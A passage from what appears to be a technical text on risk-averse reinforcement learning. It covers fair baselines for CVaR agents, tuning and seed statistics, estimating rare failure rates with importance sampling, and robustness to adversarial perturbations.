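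To learn about the last state, the agent must carry on 24 times in a row. At ε = 0.9, even an agent that already prefers to carry on does this in fewer than one episode in a million. At ε = 0.1, it does so in 29% of episodes. The task is therefore a hard test for undirected exploration, but it is hard because the last state is far away. The bad outcomes there are common, unlike the catastrophe in the gamble.

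A badly tuned ε would have made this test unfair, so Keramati and colleagues tried ten schedules, five linear and five exponential. The best one lowered ε linearly from 0.9 to 0.1 over 5,000 steps. For their own method, they tried only four values of the optimism constant c. The extra trials give the baseline more chances of a lucky score. If all settings were equally good, the best of ten would still beat the average setting by about 1.5 standard errors, compared with 1.0 for the best of four. But a schedule has a start, an end and a speed, so ten trials explore its options less thoroughly than four trials explore a single constant. The optimistic method converged quickly to the best possible CVaR and beat the baselines. It also beat epsilon-greedy exploration at risk levels of 10% and 50%.

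They scored the epsilon-greedy agents with ε set to zero. At ε = 0.1, random actions would have made even an agent that had learned the best policy replace the machine too early in 71% of episodes, which would have affected its score. Optimism should also be removed before scoring, for the same reason. In the gamble, an optimistic CVaR agent still gambles after 5,000 risky draws, but it would play safe if it acted on the same data without the optimism.

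The diabetes trials, in which the agent chooses insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, were a stricter test. Keramati and colleagues tuned both methods on one simulated adult and then tested them, with the same settings, on three others. A setting that did well by luck on the first patient would have had no advantage on the rest. They tried seven values of c, again with ten runs per method. The optimistic agent's CVaR matched or beat the epsilon-greedy agent's on all three test patients.

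They also counted the episodes during learning in which the patient had a severe episode of low or high blood sugar.

| Simulated patient | Epsilon-greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

The rates fell by between 39% and 63%. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the optimistic agent reached a safe policy sooner. Random insulin doses could also explain the gap. The best schedule started at ε = 0.9 and took about 1,100 episodes to fall to 0.1, so its agent chose most doses at random early in training. Plotting severe episodes with ε set to zero at intervals during training would show how much of the gap came from faster learning.

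The result is good evidence that optimistic exploration can reduce harm in training when bad outcomes are common. Severe episodes happened often enough in these trials for both agents to learn from them quickly. The result does not apply to the gamble, where the catastrophe was too rare for that and optimism raised the number of catastrophes.

### What a risk-neutral baseline adds

Keramati and colleagues left out agents that maximize the mean, calling such a comparison "uninformative" because the objectives differ. This is right for their main question, which is what kind of exploration finds a good CVaR policy faster, because answering it requires agents that all seek such a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about safety research. A method designed to avoid violations should beat an unconstrained agent at avoiding them, so beating it proves little, and the textbook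 recommends also comparing against other safe methods and a simple rule-based controller.

Comparing against a risk-neutral agent can show whether the task requires risk aversion. In the gamble at L = 2,000, a well-trained risk-neutral agent and a well-trained CVaR agent both play safe, so the CVaR agent's success is not evidence that its objective helped.

A risk-neutral agent is also needed for comparison in the HIV treatment simulation, the third task of Keramati and colleagues. The original simulator was deterministic, so the same policy was best for the mean and for CVaR. Keramati and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the effect of each drug and considered this enough to require a risk-averse policy. Without a risk-neutral agent, readers cannot tell whether the noise made any practical difference. The plot for the machine replacement task does include a reference, the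 performance of the best policy for the mean.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a set of eight simulated robot tasks in which agents earn reward and should keep a separate safety cost below an average of 25 per episode. In the easiest version of a task where a humanoid robot must walk under a low ceiling, all seven safe methods met this limit. Ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, also met it, with a cost of 20.2, and earned more reward than any of them. Without PPO as a reference, the safe methods' results would have looked like successes of safe learning.

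Including a risk-neutral agent also lets researchers measure how much risk aversion reduces average return, and it can reveal that training failed, as it did for the standard CVaR gradient in the driving benchmark of Greenberg and colleagues. Researchers who compared only CVaR agents could have ranked them without noticing that risk-neutral training did better than some of them. Luo and Delage include a risk-neutral policy-gradient agent. Leaving out risk-neutral agents saves computing time, but it removes half of the two-by-two design, including every comparison that tests the objective.

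### Exploration bonuses on Atari

A careful study in the mean row of the design also suggests that gains credited to directed exploration can come from better learning algorithms. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) noted that researchers had tested new exploration methods with different learning algorithms, training lengths and game settings. Their benchmark trained every method with the same learner, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, for the same 200 million frames, with five random seeds each.

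Most of the methods add a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

r = e + β × i

Here e is the reward from the game, i is the bonus and β sets its weight. Two of the methods computed the bonus from pseudo-counts. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards the agent when it fails to predict the result of its actions. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network and gives a bonus where the copy is poor, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states.

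Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent must make many correct moves before it earns any reward. The bonuses clearly helped there. Epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. A pseudo-count method from 2016 reached 5,000, matching the newer bonuses. In the other five hard games, epsilon-greedy exploration did about as well as the bonuses, and in Gravitar it did considerably better. In the easy games, the pseudo-count methods did worse than epsilon-greedy exploration in every one except Seaquest, while ICM and RND matched it.

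The games were labeled "hard" because DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration scored badly in them. Epsilon-greedy did much better with Rainbow, so Taïga and colleagues attribute part of the earlier progress to better learning algorithms. Every exploration bonus in the study also scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge with Rainbow than in its original paper.

A year later, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) added to this evidence. It introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of the game and has no explicit exploration mechanism. DreamerV2 roughly matched the ICM result of Taïga and colleagues in Montezuma's Revenge. A comparison between agents built on different learners can therefore mistake a better learner for better exploration. (DreamerV2 needed a lower discount factor for this game than for the others.)

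In the benchmark, the bonus agents also took random actions, on the same schedule as the epsilon-greedy agent, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over a million frames. The study therefore measures the effect of adding a bonus to epsilon-greedy exploration, not of replacing random actions with a bonus. Five runs per method may also be too few to detect a moderate difference. Mavrin and colleagues did replace epsilon-greedy exploration with a bonus, which helped in most hard games, but they used a different learner and only three runs per game.

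The tuning was also unequal, covering 8 settings for one pseudo-count method, 25 for the other and 54 for ICM, while the epsilon schedule stayed fixed. This favours the bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, so it cannot explain why they failed to beat epsilon-greedy exploration elsewhere. Tuning on a single game may be part of the reason, because a value of β that suits one game can make the bonus outweigh the reward in another.

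All of these results concern average scores. They are a reason to be wary of weak baselines, but they don't show how bonuses affect the rate of rare catastrophes.

### Equal chances to tune

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats tuning as part of the method and asks that every algorithm get a comparable opportunity to perform well. This does not require identical settings, because the best step size for an epsilon-greedy agent may be a poor one for an optimistic agent, and a shared default can favour one of them.

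Tomilin and colleagues found that changing one shared setting could reverse a ranking. In a task where a robot pushes a block past hazards, FOCOPS earned about 50 points, and three methods based on PPO earned between 25 and 34. When they tightened the limit on how far a single PPO update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1, the three methods rose to between 81 and 82, with costs still close to the limit of 25. FOCOPS does not use this setting. They ran three seeds per value, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

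An experimenter can equalize the search across algorithms by giving each the same number of trials. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trains agents to attack simulated computer networks, gave each algorithm 250 trials of up to five million steps and stopped unpromising trials early. It varied the random seed during the search so that a setting would not be selected just because it suited one seed.

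That study chose the settings with the highest mean reward over 100 evaluation episodes. For a CVaR agent, this criterion would favor the least cautious settings. Choosing by sample CVaR is no better when catastrophes are rare. In the gamble, a policy that always takes the risky action has a 90% chance of getting through 100 episodes without a catastrophe. If it does, its sample CVaR is 2, which is higher than the safe policy's. A larger search makes this worse because more risky policies have a chance to get through evaluation without a catastrophe. Simulating extra catastrophes and reweighting them can largely solve the problem.

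The researcher should also base the final comparison on runs that were not used for tuning. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tunes on seeds 100 to 109 and reports results on seeds 1 to 10. The diabetes trials provide a stronger test because they change the patient as well as the seed.

Reporting results for several search budgets can show whether a method needs a long search. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a protocol by Jackson and colleagues. It simulates many searches through the results of 16 policies trained for each of 60 settings. The expected success rate was 80% after 35 evaluations and 84% after 200, so most of the benefit came early. Reporting results this way would be especially useful for risk-averse agents that train outside a simulator, because every tuning run there can cause catastrophes. If an epsilon-greedy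 mean agent causes 19 catastrophes in one run of the gamble, a search over ten schedules causes about 190.

### Equal steps and separate counts of harm

Agents should also get the same number of environment steps, including any spent on warm-up or deliberately difficult episodes. Equal steps do not guarantee equal computation. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with SAC, which reuses stored transitions, and gave each 500 million steps. SAC used each transition 16 times on average, and training it on one task took 41 minutes, compared with 13 for PPO. The extra computation is reasonable if environment steps are expensive or dangerous, as on a real robot. In a fast simulator, readers may care more about computing time, so a study should report both steps and computing time.

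Agents trained for the same number of steps can also differ in how often they take risks. In the two-by-two example, the number of risky draws in 20,000 choices ranged from 1,950 to 20,000. Reporting this number lets readers tell whether an agent learned little from its catastrophes or had few to learn from.

The final policy can also hide harm in training. To measure that harm, Tomilin and colleagues calculate by how much the cost exceeded its limit over the whole of training:

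cumulative violation = (1/(dT)) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt, with t running from 0 to T

Here C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps, d is the limit and T is the length of training. A value of 0.5 means the average excess was half the limit.

P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit, learned faster than two rival methods on five of the eight tasks. But it also had the highest cumulative violation of the four methods measured on every task but one. In a task where a humanoid robot must keep below a speed limit, every method except FOCOPS, which barely learned to walk, exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end.

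Cumulative violation would stay at zero despite the catastrophe in the gamble. A disaster that has a cost of 500 and happens once in a thousand episodes adds only 0.5 to the average cost, and the limit is 25. For rare catastrophes, the experimenter should count the events directly, once during training with exploration on and once with the final policy as users would run it, including any exploration that continues after deployment.

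A fair comparison also needs both the mean and the CVaR of each final policy's return, with the CVaR calculated at the same risk level for all agents. In the gamble at L = 500, reporting only the mean would favour the gambling agents, while reporting only the CVaR would favour the safe agents and hide the average return they give up. Keramati and colleagues plot both measures for HIV treatment, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* reports both, along with the crash rate, for its car experiment.

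Even two summary figures can leave the agent's behaviour unclear. Luo and Delage found that in some simulated tasks an agent can earn high returns by wandering near its starting point, so it is hard to say what counts as risk-averse behaviour. They therefore changed the tasks so that the cautious choice was easy to recognize. In the maze, they report how often the agent takes the long path.

### Seeds and intervals

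Two runs of the same agent can differ more than two algorithms do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2021 analysis of Atari experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that when researchers compare only the averages of five runs per game, a change that only adds noise looks like an improvement more than half the time. Two equally good methods will nearly always have different averages, so ranking them without confidence intervals doesn't show that one is better.

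Tomilin and colleagues measured how many runs are needed for a useful confidence interval. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of the eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results, so a narrow interval from very few runs is weak evidence.

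These figures are for average reward and cost. A catastrophe-prone agent can look consistent across seeds for a long time because most of its evaluations contain no catastrophe. Tomilin and colleagues scored each final policy over 128 episodes, and a policy that always gambles would complete all 128 without a catastrophe 88% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging so that a few unusual runs do not dominate. This is sensible for comparing typical performance but poor for studying catastrophes. Suppose 16 of 20 training runs at L = 2,000 produce the safe policy and four produce the gambling one. The ordinary mean of their true average returns is 0.80, but the interquartile mean is 1, the same as if every run had succeeded. A study of rare disasters should report the worst runs and the share of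 runs that end in an unsafe policy.

A study can also reduce noise by pairing its runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives every method the same 50 seeds, subtracts the scores seed by seed, and resamples the seeds to obtain an interval for the average difference. Pairing helps less once two agents choose different actions, because the same random numbers then lead to different events. In the gamble, an experimenter could fix in advance the outcome of each agent's first risky draw, its second, and so on. If the list put a catastrophe at the 700th draw, every agent that reached that draw would suffer it, and no agent could score better just because its catastrophe came at a later draw.

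In the same study, when all 50 of a method's training runs reached the required stage of the task, the 95% interval for the success rate of a new run was 92.9% to 100%. Having no failures in 50 runs is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 14.

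## Measuring failures too rare for ordinary tests

The simplest way to measure how often a trained agent fails is to run ordinary episodes and count the failures. If the failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if n episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 episodes therefore takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure.

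One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester then needs about 470,000 episodes to support the same claim. An agent has to be much safer than the target to pass reliably. If it fails on average once in 200,000 episodes, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. For a 90% chance, it must fail only about once in 2.8 million episodes. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, so a million episodes without a failure in a simulator that has no storms give no bound on failures in storms.

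Measuring a failure rate takes more episodes than bounding it. After k failures, the estimate's relative standard error is about 1/√k, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. A walking robot described by He and colleagues fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 episodes. At a failure rate of one in a billion, it would take about 100 billion.

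### Comparing two agents

If neither of two agents fails a test, the test doesn't show which is safer. Suppose a tester runs both for the same number of episodes and only agent B fails. If the agents were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either, so the chance that B had all k failures would be 1/2ᵏ, which drops below 5% at k = 5. If B fails once in 100,000 episodes, the tester needs about 500,000 episodes per agent to see five failures, even if the other agent never fails.

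Smaller differences are harder to detect. If one agent fails once in 50,000 episodes and another once in 100,000, a tester needs about 1.8 million episodes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes driving studies that report failure rates without indicating their statistical validity, because such rates can mislead.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

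*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, shows that ordinary tests can miss rare failures in trained agents. In its driving task, every episode has a new track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. In its humanoid task, a simulated body starts from a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. After almost 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of recording no falls, and a test as long as training would still have about a 7% chance.

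Testing would be faster if the tester knew which starting conditions were dangerous, but the finished agent fails too rarely to reveal them. Uesato and colleagues used the training log, which contains more failures because earlier versions of the agent were weaker and acted with exploration noise. They trained a network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of noise. They left out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very frequently.

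To find a failure, the tester samples 10,000 starting poses (or 1,000 tracks), runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues compared this search with ordinary testing and with replaying starting conditions from failures during training. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, with the range over five agents in brackets.

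| Search method | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Replaying training failures | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | No failures found |
| Failure predictor | 33 (19–56) | 5 (3–11) |

Finding a humanoid fall took 76 minutes, including the time to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. With a tenth as many candidate poses, the search still found falls, but the median number of episodes needed rose from 33 to 173.

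The predictor doesn't need accurate probabilities for this. Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. A predictor that misjudges only the agent's weakness gets every probability wrong by the same factor, so it still ranks the starting conditions correctly.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

The search deliberately picks dangerous conditions, so its failure count greatly overstates the ordinary rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which also keeps estimates unbiased when a designer oversamples catastrophes in training. They draw a starting condition x from its ordinary distribution and run the agent on it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted failure probability. The estimated failure rate is

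p̂ = Z × (1/n) Σ Cᵢ / √f(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of episodes the agent runs, and Cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The tester can calculate Z, the average of √f over ordinary starting conditions, without running the agent. If the predictor is exact, the square root gives the lowest possible variance. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is inexact, as long as f is above zero wherever failures can occur.

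For example, suppose one starting pose in 1,000 is hard and leads to a fall 1% of the time, while all other poses lead to a fall once in a million. The overall failure rate is about one in 91,000. With an exact predictor, a search can use only hard poses and find a fall after about 100 episodes, roughly 900 times faster than ordinary testing. The weighted estimate uses hard poses in 9% of its episodes and is about nine times as efficient as ordinary testing. It gains less because it must also sample the other poses, which cause 9% of all falls.

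In the experiments, the reduction in episodes was smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a single failure. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, the weighted method needed 15,000 episodes and ordinary testing needed 510,000. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000. These are reductions by factors of 34 and 14, compared with 3,100 and 198 for finding a single failure. Uesato and colleagues had reliable reference rates for checking the estimates, based on 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes and 5 million driving episodes.

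They then tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Under ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester could only choose among them at random. The weighted estimates led to a version that was more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the safest either. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, it failed once in 50,000 episodes, while the predictor led to a version that failed once in 100,000. (The reference rates in this comparison come from 160,000 episodes per version. A version with no failures in that many episodes could still fail once in 53,000.)

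### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations similar to the ones where its earlier versions failed. In the humanoid task, replaying old failures usually found new ones faster than ordinary testing, which supports the assumption. But for one of the five agents, none of the old failures recurred, although the agent could still fall.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *DreamTest*. After training three agents, they ran them again from starting configurations in the training logs. The agents' tasks were parking a car, controlling a humanoid and driving from camera images. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

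| Result with the finished agent | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed again where training had failed | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Failed where training had succeeded | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of its failures where training had succeeded | 30% | 57% | 44% |

Configurations that caused a failure in training were at least nine times as likely to cause one in the finished agent. Training failures are still an incomplete guide, since between 30% and 57% of the finished agents' failures came from configurations that had caused no trouble in training. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their agents also failed in between 1.4% and 12.8% of episodes, so the test provides little evidence about whether training failures predict those of an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes.

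Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained similar predictors on three agents of the same kinds. Their best parking predictor ignored the first half of training, when failures were less informative about the finished agent. On held-out training data, the predictors caught only 12–48% of failures. A search that used them to modify promising configurations still found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. However, an estimate of the failure rate has to account for every kind of failure, whereas a search can succeed even if it misses most of them.

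A predictor that overlooks some dangerous situations can make an agent look safer than it is. In the example above, suppose that another one in 1,000 poses leads to a fall 1% of the time, but the predictor rates these poses as ordinary. The true failure rate is now about one in 48,000. A weighted test of 15,000 episodes has an 87% chance of containing no fall from the overlooked poses, and the estimate is then typically about half the true rate. A single fall from one of these poses raises the estimate to about four times the true rate.

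Uesato and colleagues point to two features that reduce this danger. Weaker agents fail more often, so a predictor trained on them tends to overestimate risk. Their humanoid predictor also gives a higher failure probability to poses unlike any in its training data. They suggest running an ordinary test in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But in the example, 15,000 ordinary episodes would have a 73% chance of containing no falls, so the parallel test would usually not reveal the error.

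Another safeguard is to mix some ordinary sampling into the test distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates of language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) both do this. If 20% of episodes come from the ordinary distribution, no failure can have a weight above 5. This limits how far one unexpected failure can move the estimate, but it doesn't make finding that failure much more likely. In the example, the largest weight is only 1.1 even without this mixing.

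### Steering random events during an episode

A predictor based on starting conditions would not help with the two-action gamble, just as restarts from risky states would not help in training. Testing the gamble efficiently requires control over its random events.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a sampler to estimate how often a controller fails. Their test controller balances a pendulum while random forces push it at each of 20 steps, and it failed about twice in 100,000 episodes. The sampler chooses each push based on the pendulum's current state, and importance weights correct the estimate for the changed probabilities. Almost no episode ends in failure at first, so the sampler learns from the episodes that came closest, and the threshold for what counts as close gradually becomes stricter.

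Each method ran for 50,000 episodes, and each test was repeated ten times. With continuous forces, the estimates from ordinary testing were wrong by about 100% on average. A single sampler trained by policy gradient was wrong by 51%, because it tended to find only one of the two directions in which the pendulum could fall. Its error varied by only about two percentage points between runs, which would have given the tester false confidence. Two samplers, each specialising in one direction, reduced the error to 10%.

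*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) found that a simple version of the cross-entropy method similarly underestimated the failure probability without the error being detected, and proposed calculating a valid upper bound instead. Mixing in ordinary episodes did not help Corso and colleagues, probably because those episodes never contained a failure. Their controller followed a fixed rule rather than a learned policy, and both of their algorithms failed in early tests with high-dimensional disturbances. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer trained their sampler towards a relaxed version of the ideal distribution. On four systems, this gave more accurate estimates than ordinary testing and earlier importance sampling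 methods.

### Searches and estimates in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on learned policies improves the search for failures. Xu and colleagues' DreamTest uses the training log to learn a model of how the agent and its environment behave at each step, then simulates whole episodes in that model. In 50 simulator runs, its best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best rival methods. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant.

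Xu and colleagues counted only failures that were not already in the training log. This matters because many searches start from old failures and can repeat them. One search for driving failures produced about 37 per run, 33 of them exact repeats. DreamTest's scores only rank configurations, so they do not give a failure rate.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where ordinary simulation had found none. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) warns that stress tests and failure-probability estimates do not guarantee performance, because they may not cover every scenario.

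Other studies estimate the failure rate. For their walking robot, He and colleagues propose testing mostly in situations with high risk scores and weighting the results to recover the ordinary failure rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies failures caused by randomness in a model's own outputs. The method alters the model's weights to make the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings that were easiest to verify. Their models generate language, so the result may not carry over to robot control.

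Engineers who test self-driving systems also use subset simulation, which divides a rare failure into a series of more common stages. A failure with probability one in 100,000 might become five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next. Practitioners involved in the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation. The method also needs intermediate stages, such as near misses, and the gamble has none. A tester who can't control what causes the loss can only count ordinary draws.

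## Robustness to adversarial perturbation

The catastrophes in the examples so far happened by chance. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an agent's environment, actions or observations in order to lower the agent's return. Researchers often use an imaginary attacker to represent errors they cannot predict, because a policy that copes with the worst sensor error of a given size also copes with every other error of that size.

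### Three threats

An attacker who alters the dynamics changes the effects of the agent's actions, for example by making a road slippery, but the agent still sees the true state and carries out the action it chose. An attacker can also interfere with the actions themselves, for example by pushing a robot or briefly taking a car's steering wheel. An attacker who alters observations changes only what the agent perceives, so the agent chooses an action that is sensible for the state it perceives but not necessarily for the true state.

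To compare these threats in the two-action gamble, suppose the actions are two levers that swap places at random between choices, with labels showing the agent which one is safe. At L = 500, a trained risk-neutral agent pulls the risky lever, and a trained CVaR agent with α = 1% pulls the safe one. The table gives the average number of catastrophes per million choices when an attacker tries to cause as many as possible.

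| Threat | Risk-neutral agent | CVaR agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Catastrophe made ten times as likely | 10,000 | 0 |
| Attacker forces the risky action on one choice in ten | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attacker may swap the labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The CVaR objective prevents every catastrophe when the attacker alters the dynamics, most when the attacker interferes with actions, and none when the attacker controls the labels.

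### CVaR as a game against an adversary

The earlier reading of CVaR as a game against an adversary makes it an exact form of protection against altered dynamics. The adversary may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α, so the lowest mean return it can cause is

min over w of Σ wᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ, with 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/α and Σ wᵢ pᵢ = 1

Here pᵢ is the original probability of outcome i, Rᵢ is its return, and wᵢ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies pᵢ.

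To make the mean as low as possible, the adversary multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by 1/α, the most allowed, then does the same for the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. All better outcomes get probability zero. The outcomes it made more likely therefore had a total probability of α at the start, counting only part of the last one if its probability could not be raised all the way. The new mean is the average over the worst fraction α of the original outcomes, which is the CVaR. Any other permitted change would move probability from a worse outcome to a better one and raise the mean.

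In the gamble at L = 500 and α = 1%, the adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 100. It raises the catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% and leaves 90% for the ordinary payoff, so the mean is

0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 2 = −48.2

This is the CVaR found earlier. Maximizing CVaR at level α is therefore the same as maximizing the mean return against this adversary.

The equivalence gives the designer a way to choose α. If the catastrophe might be twice as likely as it is in the simulator, α should be 50%. The gamble's CVaR at that level is 0.996, which equals its mean when the catastrophe has a probability of 0.002, so the agent refuses the gamble. To protect against a tenfold error, the designer needs α = 10%. To protect the tail as well as the mean, the designer multiplies the tail level by the α that guards against the error. If no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely, an agent's CVaR at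 10% in the altered environment cannot fall below its CVaR at 1% in the original one.

The adversary can change only how likely outcomes are, so the guarantee does not cover a loss that turns out to be 5,000 instead of 500, or an outcome that was impossible in training, because its probability stays at zero. For example, if the safe action never lost 500 in training, but an attacker or a change in the weather later makes it do so once in a hundred choices, no value of α would have made the agent account for that loss.

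In the cliff-walking gridworld, transitions are deterministic, so the CVaR of a deterministic policy's return equals the return itself at every risk level. A CVaR agent that plans with these dynamics therefore walks along the cliff edge, as a risk-neutral agent does. A robot that followed this plan would have no protection if its wheels slipped.

### A budget for the whole episode

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the equivalence to tasks with many steps. Their adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, but it has one budget for the episode. If δₜ is the factor by which it multiplies the probability of the transition at step t, every possible trajectory must satisfy

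δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

They proved that the worst expected total cost under this limit equals the CVaR of the total cost. At α = 1%, the adversary can make one transition 100 times as likely, two transitions each ten times as likely, or ten transitions each about 1.6 times as likely.

The adversary's budget explains the plan that seemed odd in the earlier two-step example, where the episode began with a loss of 10 in 25% of cases and the agent then chose between safety and the gamble. At α = 25%, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 4, which is just enough to make the first loss certain. This uses the whole budget, so after the loss, the agent faces the gamble's true odds and should take the gamble.

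Iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step, corresponds to an adversary with a new budget at each step. Over ten steps at α = 50%, this adversary can make a trajectory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, while the adversary of Chow and colleagues can only double its probability. Iterated CVaR is therefore a better choice if a fault such as a worn brake could make every step of the episode more dangerous, but it is needlessly cautious if things can go wrong only once or twice.

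The equivalence holds for any fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also used it to build the algorithm described earlier, which adds the current risk level to the state and can return the wrong policy. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) traced this error to the algorithm letting the agent choose its action after the adversary has divided its budget, when the agent has to settle on a policy before the adversary moves.

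For example, suppose an agent receives 2 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4. At α = 50%, both choices have a CVaR of 1, but the algorithm calculates 1.33, which no policy can achieve. The algorithm assumes that the agent gambles when the adversary has spent its whole budget on making tails certain, and that it takes the certain payoff when the adversary has kept some budget to worsen the gamble's odds, but a real agent can't do both.

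A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix this. Hau and colleagues note that the error affects several later papers, including an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

The algorithm can also be too cautious. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) points out that when the adversary gives a branch of the episode zero probability, the algorithm plans for the worst possible outcome in that branch. Suppose the catastrophe in the two-step example gives a reward of −5 instead of −500. If the episode begins without the loss of 10, even a catastrophe leaves the agent better off than in the worst quarter of episodes, so gambling cannot lower the CVaR. The algorithm still plays safe because a certain reward of 1 is better than a possible −5, and so it gives up an average reward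 of 0.993. Like Rigter's remedy, the paper's is to break ties in CVaR by the mean.

### Training against an opponent

The usual defence against interfering actions is to train the agent with an opponent. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second learning agent applies forces or takes actions that disturb the first one, called the protagonist. The opponent's reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. In the version that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, describe, training alternates between the two. The opponent learns while the protagonist's policy stays fixed, and then the protagonist learns while the opponent's policy stays fixed. The protagonist's goal is the policy π that solves

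max over π, min over ν of E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)]

where ν is the opponent's policy, aₜ is the protagonist's action and bₜ is the opponent's.

Training against an opponent addresses a problem that CVaR does not solve, because the opponent produces disasters that ordinary training would rarely or never include. Suppose the opponent decides the outcome of one risky draw in ten and chance decides the others. The agent then sees a catastrophe on about 10% of its risky draws, and the gamble's mean at L = 500 falls to −48.7, close to its CVaR at 1%.

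The two methods differ when the catastrophe is rarer. At a natural rate of one in a million, the gamble's CVaR at 1% is 1.95, and a CVaR agent accepts it. The opponent still causes a catastrophe on one draw in ten, so the agent trained against it refuses the gamble, and would do so even if the natural rate were one in a trillion. This helps a designer who does not know the rate, but it can make the agent far too cautious if the opponent can do things that no real disturbance could.

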